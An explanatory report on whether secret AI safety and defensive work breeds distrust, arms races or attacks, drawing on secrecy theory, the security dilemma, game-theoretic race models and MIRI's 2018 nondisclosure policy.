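# Secret AI safety and defensive work, and whether it provokes distrust, arms races or attacks

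## What counts as secret safety or defensive AI work, and why it is kept secret

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that use it, keep some of their protective work secret, such as tests for dangerous abilities, filters against misuse, and tools that find weak points in software before criminals do. Critics claim that this secrecy breeds distrust, pushes rivals into a race and at worst invites attacks, while defenders answer that openness would help criminals and competitors. In September 2025 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, was testing a system that moved individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a more cautious model, and users could learn of a switch only if they asked. Many users, especially paying ones, resented this. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quoted one user's complaint about "silent overrides, secret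 safety routers" that nobody could turn off.

Safety work is research, testing or safeguards meant to prevent harm from AI systems. A defensive capability is a tool or skill for protecting against attack, such as the ability to find software flaws in order to repair them. The same ability can usually be used to break in, and capabilities that serve both defence and attack are called dual use. Companies that sell such tools can have trouble telling the two uses apart. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for programmers, warns that the company's automated detection may mistake ordinary security work for something harmful and reroute the requests to a fallback model.

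A lot of safety work has little or no dual use. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to culture a pathogen cannot hurt a rival company or a foreign state, whether or not anyone knows about it.

### Degrees of secrecy

The legal scholar David Pozen wrote *Deep Secrecy* (2010) about governments, but his main distinction applies fairly well to companies too. A secret is deep when outsiders do not know it exists, and shallow when they know someone is withholding something but not what it is. Pozen took the idea from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele and illustrates it with a boss who holds a closed-door meeting about an employee's performance. What he said there is a shallow secret if she knows the meeting took place and a deep one if she doesn't. She can ask about it or complain only if she knows it happened.

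Pozen measures a secret's depth by how many people know it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they learn it. The sort of people can matter more than the number. In his hypothetical CIA plot to assassinate a foreign leader, a handful of Justice Department lawyers might change the outcome if they heard of it, because their job is to enforce the law. Similarly, an AI company that shares a dangerous test result with a regulator or an outside testing body makes the secret much shallower, even though the public learns nothing.

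A developer would be practicing deep secrecy if it trained a model to find software flaws, used it to repair its own systems, and told nobody outside the company that the model existed. This example is hypothetical because a case that anyone could cite would no longer be a deep secret.

Shallow secrecy is closer to the industry's normal condition. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) observe in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that AI companies have generally preferred to hide how they collect data, train their models and fine-tune them (adjust a trained model's behaviour with further training). Outsiders know that companies fine-tune models, partly to make them refuse harmful requests, but few know exactly how they do it.

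With restricted access, a developer announces a system publicly but lets only chosen parties use it. For example, OpenAI's pilot programme Trusted Access for Cyber lets particular people and organisations keep using its models for potentially high-risk security work without interruption. Anthropic's Project Glasswing rests on the same idea. A covert safeguard is a protective measure that changes what a product does without telling the user when it acts. The ChatGPT router was one. Another was the first version of a limit in Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026. That version would have weakened the model's help with building advanced AI systems. It would "not be visible to the user", according to the passage that Willison (2026) excerpted from the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

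Delayed disclosure keeps information secret only for a time. Its best-developed form is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes after a delay that leaves time for a repair. A researcher who discovers a phrasing that defeats a chatbot's safeguards can do the same. Pozen judges timing by whether the news arrives while outsiders can still influence the decision. News of an assassination plot, for example, comes too late the day after the assassination. By that standard, a worrying test result that a developer publishes a month after releasing a model was a deeper secret than the month's delay might suggest.

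The same measure can fall at two points on this scale, depending on how it is described. Pozen's example is the atomic bomb. Americans in the Second World War knew that their government was developing weapons, which made the project a shallow secret in that sense, but hardly any of them could have guessed at a nuclear weapon. The ChatGPT case is similar. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had announced in a blog post that it would reroute conversations in moments of "acute distress", and only later did Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, describe a system that covered sensitive and emotional topics in general. OpenAI could fairly have pointed to the announcement, but users could fairly have replied that it gave them no notice of what they then encountered.

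### Why developers keep quiet

The plainest reason for secrecy is to prevent misuse. Information that helps a defender may also help a criminal, and Pozen treats keeping such information from people who would do harm with it as the quintessential case for state secrecy. Hall and colleagues add a qualification from computer security, where a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it and an attacker may find it unaided. If that happens, secrecy has kept people who didn't know about the flaw from repairing it or avoiding it in their own designs.

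Developers also worry that people will get round a safeguard once they know how it works. Computer security specialists have long been wary of this argument. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system must stay safe even if the enemy steals its design, and specialists now use "security by obscurity" as a criticism. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding the design of a well-built system makes an attack harder, but they object to hiding it as the *main* protection. It is unclear whether AI filters can meet Kerckhoffs's standard. A filter that works only while nobody knows what triggers it does not, though a developer with nothing better may reasonably prefer a fragile filter to none.

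Testers also have good reason to keep their materials secret, because a model trained on a test's questions and answers can pass without having the skill. But outsiders then have to take the score on trust.

Competition is another reason for secrecy. Anthropic defended the Fable 5 limit partly by saying it would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms of service. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card* allowed that the motive might be as much commercial as protective and called it legitimate either way. Ordinary trade secrecy needs no safety justification, because a method that cost money to develop is worth more while others lack it. Companies may also keep quiet to limit their legal exposure, since publishing a document that describes a danger gives future plaintiffs evidence that the company knew about it. And where a government classifies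 a defensive tool, the developer who built it may have no choice but to keep it secret.

Developers benefit directly from protecting trade secrets, limiting legal risk and holding back rivals, even when they sincerely think those rivals are reckless. A disinterested person could share their worries about misuse, evasion and spoiled tests, but secrecy for these reasons also spares the company embarrassment, because outsiders can't show that a hidden safeguard is weak or a hidden test is easy. Classification mainly protects the state, although Pozen, following Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, notes that officials also use secrets to raise their own standing.

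Outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons applies in a given case, and that alone is grounds for suspicion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" at the companies that build the most capable models. The public lacked information about safety practices and testing before release, among other things. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach that includes third-party evaluation. An independent evaluator can check a safety claim without publishing everything behind it, so a developer that worries only about misuse has little reason to keep one out, and the other reasons better explain a refusal.

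### The security dilemma

The classic statement of the claim that defensive work can provoke a rival comes from international relations. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. A householder, by contrast, can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the Germans knew that the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the British intended. The dilemma can therefore arise even when no state wants a war.

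Jervis thought the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether others can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one, which gives four possible situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell defence from offence** | Doubly dangerous; arms races are likely | The dilemma remains, but both sides may still find security |
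| **Others can tell defence from offence** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and comes with warning | Doubly stable |

Telling defence from offence is hard. Jervis notes that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive because they must wait for the enemy's aircraft to arrive. He still considered the distinction meaningful. Fixed fortifications cannot occupy territory, and heavy mobile guns help an attacker more than a defender. Where the distinction holds, peaceful states can recognise one another by what they build, get warning when a neighbour starts to arm for conquest, and agree to ban offensive weapons.

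All three benefits depend on seeing what the other side has. Jervis says states get warning because a rival can seldom disguise its purchase of offensive weapons, and the purchase takes time. Software is easier to hide because building it doesn't require visible facilities such as dockyards. If a developer or government hides a defensive AI tool, rivals can't inspect it and see that it is harmless, so it falls in the top row of the table with everything else they can't identify as defensive. Jervis also remarked that weapons and strategies that rely on surprise are almost always offensive, so a rival who discovers a hidden program has some reason to see it as a threat.

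That inference applies poorly to much of AI safety, however. Testers hide a test set because it would be useless if known, and a test set cannot be used to attack anyone. The inference is stronger for a hidden tool that finds software flaws, because the tool can be used for attack as well as defense.

Jervis also describes a case in which a defensive system would alarm a rival even without secrecy. Under nuclear deterrence, each side is safe because it can destroy the other's cities in reply to an attack. A state that learned to shield its own cities would escape that threat and could act aggressively. Openness would not calm its rival, because the rival would already understand the system correctly. This was one rationale for the agreements that limited anti-missile defences.

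### Three claimed effects, and what would show them

The mildest claimed effect is distrust, meaning that people who learn of the concealment then believe less of what the developer tells them. On Pozen's account, a deep secret, one whose existence people don't know about, does no direct damage to trust until it is discovered. People then feel duped, and the damage should be worse than with a secret they already knew existed. Good evidence would compare people who discover a hidden measure with people whom the developer told about the same measure beforehand. Angry posts are weaker evidence. They show that some ChatGPT users were furious in September 2025, but not how many users minded or whether the anger lasted.

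Escalation means that a rival increases its effort or cuts back on safety in response to what it sees or suspects. It is hard to prove, because competing companies and states have other reasons to hurry. If two developers both speed up after one becomes secretive, that is very weak evidence of escalation. Convincing evidence would be a record of the rival's reasoning, such as minutes, budgets or later testimony, showing that the hidden programme was a reason for its decision.

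A vigilante response is unlawful action by private people against a project they distrust. The best evidence of the motive is the attacker's own account, in a manifesto or before a court. An attack on a secretive company may not be a response to its secrecy, because the attacker may hate what the company does openly. Whistleblowing, where an insider reports wrongdoing, is a separate matter, though secrecy may contribute to it too. Pozen suggests that deep secrets are more likely to leak than the small number of people who know them would suggest, because an unhappy insider has few colleagues to argue with and may see full publicity as the only remedy.

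### Fear of the secret and fear of the thing

Nearly all the evidence is hard to interpret because someone who discovers a hidden tool learns both that it exists and that its makers hid it. If that person then becomes alarmed, either fact could be the cause.

One can separate reactions to a capability from reactions to its concealment by asking whether the same people would have reacted as strongly if the developer had announced it openly. Real cases occasionally come close to this comparison. Critics of Fable 5 objected to its restrictions "and especially the secrecy around them", in the words of Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, which combines the two causes. Anthropic then kept the restriction but revised the safeguard so that it visibly handed the request to another model. Any complaint that continued after the change was about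 the restriction. The reverse comparison is to ask how people react when a company hides something harmless.

The effects of secrecy and of the capability itself may not simply add up. Outsiders who cannot see how far a capability reaches may assume the worst, in which case concealment makes it more frightening and there is no sensible way to divide the alarm between the two. Secrecy could even be less likely than openness to cause escalation, because a rival who never hears of a powerful tool has nothing specific to race against, while an announcement might prompt it to start racing.

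The sample is also an obstacle. In a footnote on why his claims about depth are so hard to test, Pozen observes that researchers can study particular deep secrets only after they have come out, and can never be sure how these compare with the ones that remain unknown. The record therefore leaves out secrets that held and provoked nobody.

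## Models of races between rivals who cannot see each other's capabilities

Historians can study only the secrets that came out, but a theorist can model the same race with the rivals' capabilities hidden and then with them visible. Any difference in danger between the two versions is due to secrecy, not to the capabilities themselves. The results depend on the theorist's assumptions, which vary between models. In some models secrecy makes a race safer, and in others it prevents rivals from both holding back. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether a rival who learns of the other's capabilities still has time to respond.

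### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a model that later work on AI races keeps returning to. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. The team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so each unit of safety cancels one unit of capability, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

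A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is small, all the teams have nearly the same capability, and any of them can take the lead by dropping its precautions. If μ is large, the gaps between teams are usually too wide for that to work.

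Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They do this for cases where no team knows any team's capability, where each team knows only its own, and where every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

In the first condition a team does not know even its own capability. This is plausible, since an organisation can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard AI is to build. All teams then choose the same safety level, *s*. Suppose one of them reduces its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, because it expects *s* if it wins and (1 − *e*)*s* if an equally careful rival does. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely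 by ε. Gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions.

When each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams take more care. A team with capability *x* chooses a level of care *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1.

When all capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter. If the leader has an advantage of Δ and a safety level of *s*, the second team can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below *s*, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can raise its safety until those two amounts are equal, at *s* = Δ/*e*, and it can be completely safe if its lead is at least *e*.

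With an enmity of 0.8, a leader who is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.125, which leaves an 87.5 percent chance of disaster. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.025, and its expected payoff would be no higher than if it let the leader win (0.2 × 0.125 is also 0.025). With a lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls to 25 percent. A lead of 0.8 or more allows complete safety.

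### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Putting numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
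| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, because a team that knows nothing has no particular reason to think that it is behind and must take risks to win, or that it is nearly tied with a rival. But no policy of secrecy can produce that condition, since a developer still knows its own capabilities. The relevant comparison for secrecy is therefore between the last two columns.

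There, openness is usually worse when capabilities vary widely. With private knowledge, a team takes risks only if its own capability is low, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The chance of that shrinks as 1/μⁿ. With public knowledge, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, however strong both are, and the chance of a close second shrinks only as 1/μ. Two highly capable teams will therefore both take risks if they can see that they are level, whereas without that knowledge each would assume it was probably ahead and be careful.

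Low enmity combined with a narrow range of capability reverses the order, as the fourth row shows.

The formulas hold enmity fixed while the information changes, an assumption critics of secrecy would dispute. In the last row, hiding capabilities lowers the risk from 23 to 19 percent. But if concealment turned mild rivals into bitter ones, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would instead rise to 33 percent (second row). Armstrong and colleagues allow for this only in a footnote, where they remark that secrecy can interfere with building trust and so make agreements harder to reach. They also list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, which is in tension with keeping knowledge private.

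### When luck also decides the winner

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the set-up, but has two states instead of several teams and makes the result depend partly on chance. A state's chance of winning depends on how far its score exceeds its rival's and on a number *m*, called decisiveness. If state 1 leads by *d*, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where e is here the base of natural logarithms. With a lead of 0.2, state 1 wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6, and almost always if *m* is 50.

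Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which line of research will work, and high when the technology is an improved version of something that already exists. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as a case where decisiveness rose. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and they spent heavily to build one.

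Revealing capabilities can make the states more careful or less careful. If they learn that they are far apart, the laggard has little to gain by taking risks and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. If they learn that they are close, both cut their precautions drastically.

The second effect is stronger when decisiveness (*m*) and enmity are high and capabilities vary widely. As decisiveness falls, the first effect becomes stronger, and public information becomes safer than private. In an open, close race the scores are nearly level, so a fall in decisiveness quickly reduces how much a state gains by cutting corners on safety, and both states soon raise their safety. In a secret race the winner tends to be well ahead, so the same fall at first hardly changes either state's chances of winning, and safety recovers slowly. A race in which no state knows even its own capability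 is at least as safe as one with private knowledge at every level of decisiveness.

In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot (μ = 1.44, enmity 0.9), the order switches at *m* = 6, where a lead worth a fifth of the whole range of precautions gives better than three-to-one odds of winning. Even above that value, openness need not add much risk. As *m* grows without limit, their model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues, whose formulas give a risk of about 49 percent in this case whether capabilities are public or private.

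So the case for secrecy over openness is stronger if progress in AI mostly means scaling up methods that everyone understands than if it depends on ideas nobody has had yet.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of gaps between rivals that are hidden or visible, and large or small. Their example of a hidden gap believed to be large is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile production without backing up the claim, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans built quickly. By 1961 they had 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4, and they had learned that their estimates were wrong. The example of a visible, small gap is the satellite Sputnik, whose launch in 1957 made President Eisenhower give priority to a programme he had let drift. The example of a hidden, small gap is South Africa's nuclear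 weapons programme. The country assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, and no rival raced to match a programme whose scale it did not know. The example of a visible, large gap is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which leaves most states far behind the nuclear powers. Most of those states have not tried to catch up.

These cases show that the pattern is possible, but they don't test it. The missile race fits worst. If a mistaken belief about a Soviet lead had driven the Americans, they should have eased off in 1961, but they had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. South Africa fits better and is a counterexample to the claim that hidden programmes provoke rivals, though one case is weak evidence of how often they do.

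### Rivals who can respond

In the models by Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues, each side chooses only once. No side can slow down in return for a rival doing the same, so information can frighten the sides but never reassure them into a deal. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same, though Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) starts from that exchange.

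Each of two firms advances its technology until it stops for good. Better technology raises a firm's own profit and lowers its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, every period carries some chance of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits, and that chance never falls as the frontier moves out. A firm may be unable to see whether its rival has stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the percentage gain in profit from advancing a little further, while its rival stands still, no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

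This result weakens when news arrives late, because a firm that stops first must wait while its rival gains on it and the risk continues. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, though, the average delay has to be more than 15 times as long as a continuing race takes, on average, to bring disaster. So between firms that know each other to be rational, even a very slow signal is enough to rule out the endless race.

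Once each firm suspects that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, faster detection has two opposing effects. It makes stopping first safer, because a rational rival will soon follow. But a firm also loses less by continuing until it has proof that the rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. In the same example, suppose each firm gives the other odds of 9 to 100 (about an 8 percent chance) of being rational. If the average detection delay is more than about 2.3 units, both firms stopping at once is a possible equilibrium. Between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, the only equilibrium is racing to disaster. Below about 0.6 units, rational firms can cooperate again.

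This is a valid argument against partial transparency, but with the example's numbers it applies only if each side thinks there is a roughly 7 to 12 percent chance that the other is rational. Below about 5 percent, no amount of transparency helps. Above 12 percent, whenever faster news ends one form of cooperation, it makes another possible.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the firms can speed up and slow down as they please. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. The firms are "pacing" if both keep level with it. When the risk is low, pacing from a level start can't last, because either firm does better by racing. At middling risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria,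 and which one the firms end up in depends on what each expects of the other. At high risk, pacing is still an equilibrium but endless racing is not.

They then add the kind of secrecy that AI companies practise, where a firm develops a model internally and its rival sees it only at release, after a lag *L*. A firm that breaks away from pacing can run at full speed unnoticed for the whole lag. By the time its rival finds out, the firm has a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*), which the rival can't close even by racing. Pacing fails at any lag if the risk is low, and survives any lag if the risk is high enough. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing holds only up to a maximum lag.

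As a rough illustration, suppose that safety advances at half the firms' top speed and that the risk of disaster is a constant 0.75 per unit of time, and take the profit and discount figures from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations. Under their formula, the longest lag at which the arrangement holds is then about 0.27 units of time. In that time, a firm going at full speed would multiply its profit by about 1.7 if its rival stood still. The arrangement would break down if a secret were worth much more than that.

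Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests frontier models. The evaluator shortens the lag before rivals learn of a firm's progress, so the firm gains less by breaking away. Their model probably understates the harm of hidden work, because it assumes that only released AI systems can cause a disaster. Most people who worry about internal models think an unreleased system can be dangerous too.

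Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. Tan models a race in which the first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize and a catastrophe hits everyone alike. Each player expects the rival to deploy if it waits, so it faces the same expected harm from a catastrophe either way, and a larger catastrophe does not make anyone more careful. Tan even finds that a larger catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss. Tan argues that verification slows such a race during development but makes it unstable at the end, when one side may be close enough to break out.

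Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found the opposite: mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model describes the moment before a race starts, while his describes a race already under way. His model differs in the same way from that of Fudenberg and Koh, who find that higher risk favours pacing. In their model, a firm can lead a rival to hold back by holding back itself, whereas Tan's players assume that the rival will accelerate. Whether Tan is right about AI depends on whether restraint by one leading developer could still change what another does, and no model can settle that.

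### How much monitoring a pause needs

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how good monitoring must be to keep two countries that have agreed to pause from advancing in secret. In its example, the follower is six months behind the leader. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race, and a country that advances without being stopped gets 3.2. If monitors find the secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating no longer has a higher expected payoff than keeping the pause once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

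That threshold is low, so a pause doesn't require anything close to complete openness. But a country that cheats anyway still goes undetected 68 percent of the time.

Monitoring has to detect cheating before the cheat catches up, and the time available shrinks because computing power keeps growing during the pause. In Gan's example, a follower would need 12 months to catch a halted leader if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated a year later and 5.7 months after two years. Monitoring must therefore become more intensive, but each country will pay for it only up to what it gains from the agreement. In the example, voluntary cooperation lasts 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out a deal from the first day. Gan warns that the payoffs are illustrative and that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival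 and control, so the direction of the result is more believable than the exact number of months.

### What it costs to be seen

Gan counts monitoring as an expense, like salaries for inspectors. He notes that this leaves out Coe and Vaynman's (2020) argument that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to show that a state is complying can also threaten its security. An inspector who confirms that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model also learns the data centre's location and size, and perhaps how to disable it. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection is enough for the rival to trust it without exposing the inspected state to attack. For defensive software, the range of acceptable levels may be very narrow. A government could show that its flaw-finding tool serves defence by listing the flaws it has found, but attackers could exploit any the government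 hadn't yet repaired.

Sharing knowledge with a laggard is another way of lifting secrecy, and the models differ on whether it helps. In the public race of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader who helps the runner-up narrows its own lead and has to be less careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, studies a race that unfolds over time. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise it, a larger gap makes the race riskier if enmity is high and safer if enmity is low. One plausible reason for the first effect is that a bitter laggard who is far behind can hope to win only by being reckless. It would follow that sharing knowledge with a laggard lowers the risk between bitter rivals and raises it between friendly ones, though a leader would generally rather help a friendly rival.

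A leader can also offer a rival knowledge in return for staying out of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the Non-Proliferation Treaty as this kind of deal, in which states open their nuclear programmes to view and receive peaceful nuclear technology in exchange. Such a deal can reduce the laggard's motive to race even if the gap in weapons remains.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a much harsher proposal that does not rely on trust. It suggests that the United States and China could hold each other back by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

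Tan's argument that shared catastrophes don't deter doesn't apply to sabotage, which falls on the racer alone. Tan also finds that a large enough private penalty stops players from deploying at a loss. The difficulty is that a government has to know, early enough to act, that a rival's project is near the dangerous point. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Bas and Coe (2016) on states that try to acquire new weapons. In that work, a strong state's estimate of how soon its rival will finish predicts preventive war better than the existence of a programme does. Under a sabotage threat, then, a hidden project is in danger if outsiders guess that it is nearly done, whether or not they are right. That includes a hidden defensive project if it runs on the same kind of data centre.

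The threat also gives each side a reason to conceal and disperse its computing, which makes the other side's estimates worse. Gan reports that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. Gan's shrinking window is an example, since a government that needs eight months to notice a breakout and act has enough time in the first year but too little in the second.

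### Withholding a safety method

In most of these models, rivals conceal their capabilities, their pace or a decision to stop. Withholding a capability can protect people, at least for a while. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a model of when developers should release AI systems, public release leads to a race in which everyone must keep advancing just to hold their position, while a temporary gap in capability leaves people better off. The evidence is thin, because the capability figures came from a panel of language models that converted benchmark results into the rates used in the calculation. But the idea is reasonable, since a tool that can be used for attacks is less dangerous while fewer people have it.

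A pure safety method is different, because a rival who has it is less likely to cause a disaster that hits everyone. Two models come close to this case, though in neither does one side have a finished method and decide whether to tell the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as well as the winner's. Each state then takes less care, because part of the benefit goes to the other. If enmity is 0.9, no state knows any state's capability and both sides' precautions count equally, each state chooses only 55 percent of the safety level it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered (provided neither level reaches the ceiling of complete safety). Gan's model is closer. In it, the pause lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9 if the follower commits itself to matching the leader's safety research and inspectors can verify this.

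In an example invented for this report, firms A and B are equally likely to finish first. Each values its own success at 1, the other's success at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. Whichever firm finishes first has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster. A then discovers a training method that cuts this chance to 10 percent without taking extra time or making a system more capable.

If A keeps the method to itself, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 from winning plus 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 from losing, or 0.60. If it tells B, the second part becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 and the total rises to 0.675. B gains more, going from 0.525 to 0.675, and the chance of disaster falls from 25 to 10 percent. A does better by helping its rival because a disaster caused by B would harm A too. This result does not depend on what either firm knows about the other's capability.

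A might still keep the method secret for either of two reasons. First, if enmity is total, so that B's success is worth nothing to A, A gets 0.45 whether or not it shares the method, and any inconvenience in publishing is reason enough not to. Second, the method might speed B up, for example by replacing a slower precaution that B already takes. A should then share it only if A's own chance of winning stays above one in three. Both reasons come from rivalry and not from misuse, since a method that only makes systems safer can't be misused.

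It also matters whether B knows that A has such a method. If it does, it can offer something in return, perhaps a slower pace. If not, it has no reason to ask for the method and goes ahead with a 40 percent chance of disaster.

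## Arguments among AI safety researchers about secret research and secret plans

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, faced a version of firm A's choice between sharing a safety method and keeping it secret. It announced that it would stop publishing most of its research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. MIRI was the largest group working purely on the danger that AI poses to human survival, according to *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison* (2018). Its motives are easier to judge than a company's because it had no products to sell or market share to protect.

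### MIRI closes its research

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, wrote that MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because release promised a particular benefit for safety. He described the hidden work only in outline. Staff were writing software, much of it in Haskell, to test their ideas about alignment. They hoped to find a new basis for machine learning that people could understand from the start, unlike today's neural networks. This was a shallow secret, since outsiders knew roughly what kind of thing MIRI was withholding.

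Soares worried mainly that a better understanding of alignment might also show people how to build more powerful AI. He used two examples from mathematics to explain why he couldn't tell in advance whether it would. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which limits how large the rounding errors could be but doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. He thought MIRI should publish its insights as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but that publishing insights like probability theory could speed up the technology MIRI feared. It might take years to find out which kind an insight was.

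The strength of this argument depends on how soon developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can. Soares conceded that if existing methods were about to produce AGI, MIRI's ideas would probably come too late to influence AI capabilities. MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

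Soares also thought secrecy would help the researchers. He reported that people who expected to publish were avoiding ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet worked through. When MIRI held retreats where everyone understood that the discussions would stay private, they said they could think more freely and that their brainstorming went further. These reports are good evidence of how secrecy felt to the researchers, but weaker evidence that it produced better ideas, since outsiders couldn't compare the results.

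He also did not think outsiders would lose much. He compared MIRI's notes with the journals of Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electromagnetism by intuition and recorded it in hundreds of pages that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists, in his view, could wait for Maxwell. This argument is in tension with the worry about dangerous insights, because notes too muddled to help anyone make AI safer probably wouldn't help anyone make it more powerful either.

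Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get outside advice and raise money, and would stop it from speeding up other people's work on the same problems. He hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment, wasn't very worried about the effect on other researchers, and expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full. He didn't list the possibility that AI developers would become alarmed. This omission was reasonable because MIRI had no powerful system and Soares guessed that most outsiders would find the work of no practical interest.

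### How others saw the policy

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent organisation to stop publishing all of its findings openly. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful, if only because it would produce data about the consequences. He sounded curious rather than threatened, though his comments to a reporter may not have reflected what OpenAI thought privately.

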